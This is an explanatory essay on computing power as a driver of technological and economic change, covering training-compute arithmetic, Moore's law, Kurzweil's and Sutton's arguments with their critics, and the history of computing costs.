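# Computing power as the driver of technological and economic change, and its link to the capabilities of AI systems and robots

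## What computing power is and how it is measured

Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that a machine can do, or has done, for some purpose. It has grown by many factors of ten since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and many engineers, forecasters and economists see that growth as the main cause of technological and economic change. They think artificial intelligence (AI) and robots become more capable as computation becomes cheaper.

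People also use "compute" for the machines themselves, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The number of chips a company owns doesn't determine how much computation goes into a particular model, because the company may leave half of them idle or use them for other work.

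### Operations, speed and price

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in floating point, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Training and running an AI model consist almost entirely of these operations, which is why FLOP is the usual unit. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP per second measures speed, but both are often written as "FLOPs", which causes confusion.

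*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's B300, a current AI chip, as 2,250 trillion operations per second. The chip would reach that speed if its arithmetic circuits never had to wait for data. In practice they wait for memory and for other chips, and the Beam team got about 21% of the peak during the main stage of training, or 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. The peak speed on a specification sheet can therefore be about five times the speed a chip reaches in use.

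Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. At an illustrative price of $45,000, a chip with the B300's peak speed would provide 50 billion operations per second per dollar. Price-performance doubles if the next chip is twice as fast at the same price, or equally fast at half the price. It is different from total compute, which a developer can raise tenfold by spending ten times as much on the same chips.

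### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Computing power tends to grow exponentially, so people describe its growth by its doubling time. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is growth by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2), or 41%, per year, and by a factor of 32 (five doublings) per decade. In general, a doubling time of *T* years gives a factor of 2^(1/*T*) per year and 2^(10/*T*) per decade.

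Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Over ten years, computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows by a factor of about 100, compared with 32 if it doubles every two years. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive AI models grows about fivefold a year, or doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 3,000 in five years, compared with less than six if it doubled every two years.

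Most charts of computing power use a logarithmic scale because such growth is illegible on an ordinary chart. Each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten, so the distance from 10^24 (a 1 with 24 zeros) to 10^25 is the same as the distance from 10^25 to 10^26. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. But a factor of two, which may determine whether a project is affordable, is hard to see on a chart that spans ten factors of ten.

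### How a neural network learns and runs

Nearly all of today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one simple unit of the network influences another. These units are arranged in layers. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

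Training begins with weights that are close to random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the token that came next. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates, for every weight, which way a small change would reduce the error. It then changes every weight slightly in that direction and moves on to more text. After trillions of tokens the predictions have become good, without anyone writing rules of grammar or chemistry into the network.

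Running the finished model is simpler, because the weights no longer change. The program makes a forward pass, picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Developers train a neural network in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large and varied body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor. The two are equivalent in information theory because the better a program predicts the next token, the fewer bits it needs to store the text. Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of the intelligence that most other AI techniques merely harness.

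Pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data. The formula is short:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p*ₜ is the probability that the model assigned to the actual token at position *t*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. With a probability of one half, the loss would be about 0.69. Researchers also report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For the model with a probability of one quarter, perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

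A loss figure means little unless one knows what text it was measured on. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted formulas linking loss to a model's size, data and compute. They reserved about 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing, and warned that the constants in their formulas depend on how text is split into tokens. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) explain that OpenAI's recent figures come from a fixed test set drawn from the company's own code. These figures can show OpenAI's progress over time, but nobody can compare them with another company's loss to determine who is ahead.

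The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to practice problems, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes that models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, through reinforcement learning. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they do for a user.

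### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the number of operations that go into making a model. For language models a rule of thumb gives it to within a useful margin: six operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which adds four. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data,

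$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan and colleagues published this estimate in 2020, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used it too. The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. Attention typically accounted for less than 10% of the total computation for the models in the GPT-3 paper, and it accounted for about 2% for Beam's pretraining. Its share rises with the length of text the model handles at once, so the estimate becomes less accurate for very long documents.

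DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes enough for a worked example. Its largest 2026 model, as DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, describes it, has 1.6 trillion parameters and went through 33 trillion tokens in pretraining. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only part of the network, 49 billion parameters, works on any one token. The usual practice, which *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) also follows, is to count only these active parameters:

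$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about a tenth of 10^26 operations, a common reference point for the largest training runs. Mistakenly counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, well above that reference point. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the largest runs had probably passed 10^26. Many strong models have not passed it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, even including reinforcement learning.

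Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed per chip and the fraction of that peak achieved. In its guidelines for reporting training compute under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method and asks for accuracy within 30%. Ten thousand B300 chips running at Beam's 21% of peak would do about 4.7 × 10^18 operations per second. They would take 24 days to reach the DeepSeek total and about eight months to reach 10^26 operations.

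Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token than pretraining, because the model must write practice answers before it can learn from them. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts ten operations per parameter for each token written under one common method: two to write the token, two to recompute its probability and six for the update. The DeepSeek figure above covers only pretraining, so it understates the total computation used in training.

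### Compute for running models and for experiments

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs. It involves only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token, so the DeepSeek model needs about 98 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. A thousand-token answer takes roughly 10^14 operations, a trivial amount next to training. But a model can also write out long reasoning before it answers, and fifty thousand tokens of reasoning take fifty times as much compute as that answer. Inference compute also adds up across millions of users. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so the DeepSeek model's inference compute will match its pretraining compute once it has processed about 100 trillion tokens for users.

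Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, separately from the final training run. It includes the compute for small models trained to try out a new design and for large ones that fail. The Commission's guidelines distinguish it from training compute. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains a model on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts towards that model's training compute. Exploratory research does not count if it contributes only through what people learn from it. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, so a released model's training compute can be a small part of what its developer used to arrive at it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute,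 as one of three measures that would let the public follow the pace of AI development.

### Algorithms and data

An algorithm is a step-by-step method, and algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. One way to sort a list is to find the smallest item, put it first, then find the smallest of the rest, and so on. For *n* items this takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. Another method, merge sort, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then merges the two by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. It takes about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons. For a million names, the first method needs about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort needs about 20 million. At a million comparisons per second, the first would take about six days and merge sort about twenty seconds.

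For a list of that length, switching to merge sort saves as much time as using a computer 25,000 times as fast. For a thousand names, the gain is only about fiftyfold. No single number describes how much better merge sort is, because the gain depends on the size of the job. The same difficulty arises with improvements in AI.

Greater algorithmic efficiency makes a result cheaper by reducing the number of operations it needs, while better price-performance in chips reduces the cost of each operation. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an AI example of algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests.

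Researchers name three inputs that drive progress at the frontier of AI: compute, algorithmic advances, and the amount and quality of data. Their effects are hard to separate. A developer who doubles the training text for a given model also doubles the training compute, by the rule of six, so an improvement that seems to come from better data may come partly from the extra compute.

### Complements and substitutes

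Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is worth little without the other. A workshop with ten bicycle frames and twenty wheels can build ten bicycles, and another hundred wheels would not let it build an eleventh. Frames are then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output. Inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as when a baker who runs short of butter uses margarine, which works in most cakes.

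Most pairs of inputs fall between these extremes. A bakery can replace some of its staff with a mixing machine, but it still needs people to run the machine. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for frames and wheels and very large for near-perfect substitutes. The elasticity can also change over time. A firm that cannot do without an input this month may redesign its process over several years and need much less of it.

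## The claim that computing is the main engine of change

The argument for computing power as the main engine of change has four premises:

1. Computing power grows fast and steadily.
2. More of it makes machines more capable.
3. More capable machines change industry and the economy.
4. No other input matters as much.

The argument's last premise is that no other input matters as much as computing power. Without it, the argument shows only that computing power is one cause of change, which few people dispute. By the same reasoning, steel, electricity and schooling are causes too. The last premise is needed to call computing power the main cause, but it is also the hardest to test, because it compares computing power with every other input.

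The argument can also fail at an earlier step. A faster laptop may run a word processor no better than the old one did, and a program that beats every human at the board game Go may not change any industry.

### Growth that feeds on itself

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the broadest version of the claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats technology as a form of evolution in which people use the tools from one stage to build the next, so progress speeds up. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

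These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. In Kurzweil's account, each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and engineers then switch to another. He therefore expected that the end of Moore's law, by 2019, would matter little because three-dimensional circuits would take over.

He backed this up with a small mathematical model. Let *V* be computing speed per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed:

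$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Together these give *dW/dt* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth, and speed grows with it. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, at some rate *g*. If *k* stands for the combined constants, the solution becomes

$$W = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{k}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)\right]$$

This is a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. (The formula Kurzweil prints at this point works out to an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly, but his equations do imply the double exponential.)

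The model's weak point is its assumption that a given amount of computation always adds the same amount of knowledge. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the same feedback produces slower growth, and with constant spending that growth would be slower than exponential. The model also has no first cause, because computing power and knowledge each increase the other.

Kurzweil's forecasts allow a rough check. Like the roboticist Hans Moravec, he tried to predict when computers would match the processing power of a human brain, and he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023. At an illustrative price of $45,000 for a chip with the B300's peak speed, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10^13, or 1/400 of his forecast. This gap amounts to a delay of under nine years if price-performance doubles every year, or about seventeen if it doubles every two years.

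His economic forecast did worse. He wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate would double about every decade. Starting from 3.5% a year, which he described as the most that the US Federal Reserve considered safe, growth would have reached about 20% by 2026. No large economy grows anywhere near that fast. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil gives a likely reason in an essay excerpted on the technology news site Slashdot. Modern life depends on many things that improve more slowly than computing, such as the production of food and energy and the transport of people and goods.

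Kurzweil's curve poses a different problem for historians of technology. Most of them reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. They think that people's choices, interests and politics shape technology, a position known as social construction. Ceruzzi (2005), in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, suggested that social construction might be an emperor with no clothes. He explained in a later post for the IT History Society, *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, that the number of transistors on a chip had grown at a nearly constant rate since the 1960s, despite political and cultural upheavals. If political forces shape technology, one would expect those upheavals to have changed the rate at some point.

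Ceruzzi added that he had meant to provoke and did not believe the emperor was naked. His puzzle also has a good answer. A steady curve is weak evidence that computing power grows by itself, because people can keep it steady by aiming for it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through a cold winter. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody similarly calls the law a human construct that gave chipmakers, universities and government agencies a common target. Mollick (2006) describes how companies turned predictions based on the law into production goals, which then helped to make the predictions come true. Misa (2019), who had disputed Ceruzzi's original essay, looks for a middle ground, in which the economic and political structures of an era favour some technologies over others.

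### General methods and human knowledge

Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He said that the software mattered as well, and he hoped to get much of it by copying the design of the brain.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that researchers should stop trying to build human knowledge of a problem, or of how people think, into their systems. Over 70 years, he wrote, general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective "by a large margin". The two that seemed able to use any amount of it were search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

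Sutton argues that a researcher's computing budget hardly changes over the two or three years of a project, so the best way to improve a program in that time is to add expert knowledge. Over a longer period, the budget grows enormously. Suppose expert rules improve a program as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. If compute doubles every eighteen months, a rival program without the rules catches up in about five years, provided the rules don't become more useful as compute grows. Sutton thinks they usually become less useful, because they complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

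He gives four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on special hardware and a very deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode an understanding of the game, and the result dismayed them.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later. This time the programs also learned by playing against themselves, which taught them to estimate how promising a position was.
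- **Speech.** In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which estimate from data how likely one sound is to follow another. Neural networks later did better still, with less human knowledge and more computation.
- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges, cylinders and other features that researchers had chosen. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced them.

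These are important cases, but Sutton picked them in hindsight. He does not count the general methods that had plenty of computation and still failed. The cases also do not show how much of each success came from computation, since new algorithms and larger data sets arrived at the same time. They do show that methods built on expert knowledge lost several contests that most of the experts had expected them to win.

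The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed the networks that succeeded in vision to be convolutional, which means that they apply the same small filter to every part of an image and so can recognise a cat in any corner of it. A network without this design would have to learn to do the same from examples, which Brooks said would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

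He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Researchers could collect and label enough images to teach the network about colour, but Brooks considered that just another way of building knowledge in. He wanted them to count everything a solution requires, including human work and electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

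Brooks's complaint that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks is even truer now. He also expected slower improvement in individual chips to hold the approach back, but developers made up for it by buying more chips. Language models largely avoid the need for hand-labelled data in pretraining because the next word of a text serves as the label, though they still depend on text that people wrote.

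In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton said that large language models use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel suggested that a language model could be the foundation for such learning, noting that models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because one can work out its consequences by computation, whereas the physical world has to be learned. He accepted that nothing rules out starting from human knowledge, but said that in practice researchers who start there get locked into that approach.

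Sutton has kept to this position in 2026. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) reports that he again presented language models as both an example of his lesson and a counterexample. *Father of Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, 2026), a report in Chinese, says that he told a conference in China in July that the industry confuses the scale of its computing power with intelligence. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his new company aims to build an AI that learns continuously on about 20 watts, the figure that Brooks once used against him.

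Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", the most famous text in favour of computation, does not support the view that more chips are all AI needs. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton said "You need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. The advantage of such algorithms over their rivals grows with the available compute, as merge sort's advantage grows with the length of the list. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about a 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

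### Lucky hardware and smaller models

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers another way to read Sutton's cases. Hooker argues that a research idea may win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if a rival idea is just as good or better. She calls this a hardware lottery and thinks it has delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures.

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is the usual example. These networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Graphics processors, originally built for video games, happen to do this very well. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the lottery may continue. Chips designed for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, make it expensive to explore alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

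If Hooker is right, the victories on Sutton's list show only which methods worked best on the machines that people had, and other methods might have won on machines that nobody built. Her argument also implies that hardware matters more in one respect, since it influences which algorithms researchers pursue at all. But researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that they can write software for new kinds of chip before the chips are common, and so create a market for them.

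Hooker has since questioned whether more computation still brings better results. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay on laws that single out models by their training compute, revisits the debate over whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she says the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B has about 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B and also outperforms it. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

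These comparisons prove less than they seem to because they measure parameters rather than compute. By the rule of six, a model with 4.5% of the parameters uses as much training compute if it reads 22 times as much text. The smaller models are also newer, so they benefited from better methods and data. The examples are good evidence that size alone is a poor guide to quality and that methods and data matter a great deal, but they don't show that extra compute has stopped helping a developer who already has the best methods.

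Hooker's point about prediction is stronger. According to Dubach, she argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on particular tasks. A company can therefore know fairly precisely how much a tenfold larger run will lower the loss without knowing what the model will be able to do for a customer. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* adds that scaling does not make a model's errors predictable, so businesses have to pay people to check its work, which uses up part of the gain.

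### Four meanings of "driver"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "driver", which can mean at least four things. An input may be:

- a necessary condition, without which the change could not have happened;
- the largest share in an accounting of progress, which divides the improvement among its sources;
- the binding constraint, which holds back the result now;
- the first cause, which set off the growth of the other inputs.

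A hypothetical greenhouse increased its annual harvest from 10 tonnes of tomatoes to 40. The growth began when a gas pipeline reached the village and made heating cheap. This allowed a longer growing season, which multiplied the harvest by 1.6. The extra income paid for better varieties, which multiplied it by another 2.5. Water was plentiful throughout. Some of the fruit now rots on the vine because the owner can't find enough pickers.

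Water is necessary but explains none of the increase. On a logarithmic scale, the new varieties account for about two thirds of it and cheap heat for only a third, but cheap heat was the first cause because it paid for the varieties. The harvest is now limited by the number of pickers, so neither heat nor better plants will add to it until the owner hires more of them.

Sutton makes a claim about first causes when he calls the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for his lesson. Hooker's comparison of small and large models is about how much of the progress came from computation. Both could be right, because cheap computation may have set off a search for better methods that then contributed more than the computation did. Either view is compatible with a shortage of chips limiting what a company can do this year.

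A first cause is also first only relative to the changes it sets off. Someone decided to build the pipeline, just as chipmakers worked to keep Moore's law going. To defend computing power as the first cause of progress in AI, one has to show that it set off the growth of algorithms and data, but not that it grew without a cause of its own.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose researchers in 2005 had known everything AI developers know today but had only 2005 hardware. Kurzweil expected IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer to reach 10^15 calculations per second by that year. At full speed, such a machine would need about 300 years to do the 9.7 × 10^24 operations of DeepSeek's pretraining. At 21% of peak speed, which the Beam team achieved, it would need nearly 1,500 years.

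A smaller model would have been feasible. In one month at 21% of its peak, the machine could do about 5 × 10^20 operations, enough to train a billion-parameter model on 90 billion tokens. A model of that size can write fairly fluent prose. This estimate ignores memory limits and the difficulty of finding so much digital text in 2005.

The experiment tests whether computing power is necessary, and the answer depends on the result in question. Today's best models could not have been built with the computing power available in 2005, whatever people knew. A crude chatbot probably could have been, and people mostly lacked the method for building one.

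The reverse experiment, running old methods on today's hardware, shows what computing power would have achieved without new ideas. The answer varies greatly by method. The chess program of 1997 would search deeper and play better, but it still could not read a sentence. A speech recogniser that applied hand-written rules would run faster but make the same mistakes. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which used reinforcement learning, might have achieved much more. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was in some sense "merely a scaling up" of the same process, although it also needed an innovation in search.

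Even with perfect results from both experiments, one could not always divide the credit. Here are some invented scores on a test:

| | Old hardware | Today's hardware |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old methods | 10 | 30 |
| Today's methods | 20 | 100 |

In the table, better hardware alone adds 20 points and better methods alone add 10. The two together add 90, so 60 points appear only when both are present. Two people can agree on these numbers and still disagree about the shares, because one may credit the 60 points to hardware, for a total of 80, while the other credits them to methods, for a total of 70. This problem arises whenever two inputs are complements, and it is a reason to ask how a study handled the joint gain before accepting any single percentage.

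To find the binding constraint, one would need a different experiment that doubled a developer's supply of chips today, changed nothing else, and measured how much faster the developer's work went. Identifying the original cause is harder still, because the 2005 experiment assumes that today's methods are already known. Researchers found those methods by training a great many networks, most of which taught them little, and they could do so because computation had become cheap. If cheap computation made the methods discoverable, the 2005 experiment understates the hardware's contribution.

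## Why computing power has grown, and whether it grows by itself

Computing power grew little for most of the past two centuries. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gathers prices and speeds for 253 ways of calculating, from clerks with pencils to the personal computers of 2006. It sets the speed of hand calculation at one unit, which is roughly that of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Just before the Second World War, the best machines reached only 10 to 100 units. In the early twentieth century, a calculation still cost about a fifth as much as it had by hand.

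Then the trend broke. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the most likely year at 1944, though it can't rule out the years on either side. By 2006 a calculation cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand in 1850, after inflation. His estimates of the yearly fall in cost convert into these doubling times for price-performance:

| Period | Years to double |
|---|---:|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 |
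| 1955–65 | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |

Computing power grew very fast throughout, but its growth looks steady only on a logarithmic chart, which makes large variations look small. Nordhaus could not explain why growth slowed around the 1970s.

The acceleration in the 1940s bears on whether computing power grows by itself. Kurzweil's chart shows computing speed per dollar doubling every three years from 1910, but Nordhaus, using data on far more devices, finds almost no progress until the 1940s, although he warns that his figures before 1945 may contain large errors. The acceleration came before the transistor (1947), so Moore's law can't explain it. It coincided with the Second World War, when governments paid for machines that few businesses would have ordered. The US Army, for example, funded ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers,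 to calculate artillery tables.

### Moore's forecast

Gordon Moore's forecast began as an argument about cost. The transistors and other components of an integrated circuit, or chip, share one piece of silicon and one package, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But more components also mean more chances of a flaw, and beyond some point the factory throws away so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling about every year, and he expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

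Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined why the number of components on a chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, when it was a single transistor. The largest chips had become about 20 times bigger, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as much into the same area. Together, these changes accounted for a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components.

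Cleverness had thus contributed more than either bigger chips or finer lines, but Moore thought it could add at most another factor of four. Without it, the component count would have doubled about every 1.7 years, and he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

That forecast held up well. Nvidia's B300 has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon. This is between 21 and 22 doublings from the 65,000 of 1975, or one every 2.3 years. But the pace has slowed. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that each doubling now took the company closer to two and a half years.

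### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Moore had noticed in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster without using more power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in the 1970s. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

$$C V^2 f$$

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches per second. Suppose engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and also halve the voltage. Its capacitance halves, and it can switch twice as often. Its power falls to ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter. Four of the new transistors fit where one did before, so the chip gives off no more heat than the old one while doing eight times as much switching.

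For about three decades, making transistors smaller also made them faster. The median computer in Nordhaus's data ran at one million cycles per second in the 1960s and at 1.8 billion in 2000–2006.

In the mid-2000s chipmakers found that they could hardly lower the voltage further, because at very low voltages a transistor never switches fully off, so it keeps leaking current. With the voltage fixed, the same halving gives ½ × 1 × 2, so each transistor uses as much power as before, and four of them produce four times the heat in the same space. Clock speeds therefore stopped rising, and AI chips still run at about two billion cycles per second.

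Transistors kept shrinking, though, and engineers used the extra ones to do more things at once. At two billion cycles per second, the B300's peak speed works out to more than a million operations per cycle. Doing more at once only helps with work that can be divided up. If a tenth of a job has to run one step at a time, even a million processors can't make the whole job ten times as fast. This limit affects neural networks less than most programs because they spend nearly all their time multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be divided up. A chip that does little besides this multiplication can also leave out much of the circuitry that an ordinary processor needs.

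This has made computing power much cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that Nvidia's GB300, a version of the same chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 from 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

Across all the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. That is close to the pace of 1945–75 and much slower than that of 1985–2006. It fits the results of *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which included new types of chip and cloud computing in its measure and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

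The price of computing power also depends partly on sellers' profit margins. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the figures use what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what Nvidia charges its customers for the GB300. Some of the gap is therefore Nvidia's profit margin, which could shrink or grow without any change in engineering.

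### The effort behind each doubling

A new generation of chips needs new machines to print the circuits, new chemicals and new design software. Different companies make these, and each loses money if it is ready long before the others. To solve this problem, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps from the early 1990s until 2016. They set out what each part of the process had to achieve and when, up to fifteen years ahead, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. A supplier could then spend heavily on a new machine with some confidence that somebody would build a factory to use it.

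Those factories became very expensive. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, cites Rock's law, the prediction that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, a factory costs 32 times as much after 20 years, and a company can afford to build one only if it expects to sell far more chips.

Research became more expensive too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated growth as a product of two terms:

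$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Since density grew at a roughly constant rate, each researcher's contribution to that rate must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce of the early-1970s size would now need about 36 years for a doubling that the modern workforce completes in two.

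Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the work, objects to calling this "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is more than 30 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the early ones did, and there is no reason to expect it to take the same effort. The objection to the word is fair, because research has become enormously more productive when measured by the number of transistors it adds.

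But it doesn't support the idea that growth feeds on itself. Chip designers had better computers every year, so the feedback that Kurzweil described was already operating. Even so, the industry had to increase its human effort by about 7% a year for four decades to keep growth at the same rate.

### Progress with time or with production

Moore's law, in its general form, makes the cost *c* of a product fall exponentially with time *t*:

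$$c = c_0 e^{-mt}$$

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost depends on *x*, the total number of units that anyone has ever made:

$$c = c_1 x^{-w}$$

If *w* is 0.32, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, however long the doubling takes. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. Under Wright's law, a customer who waits will get a cheaper chip only if other people keep buying in the meantime, whereas under Moore's law the chip will get cheaper in any case.

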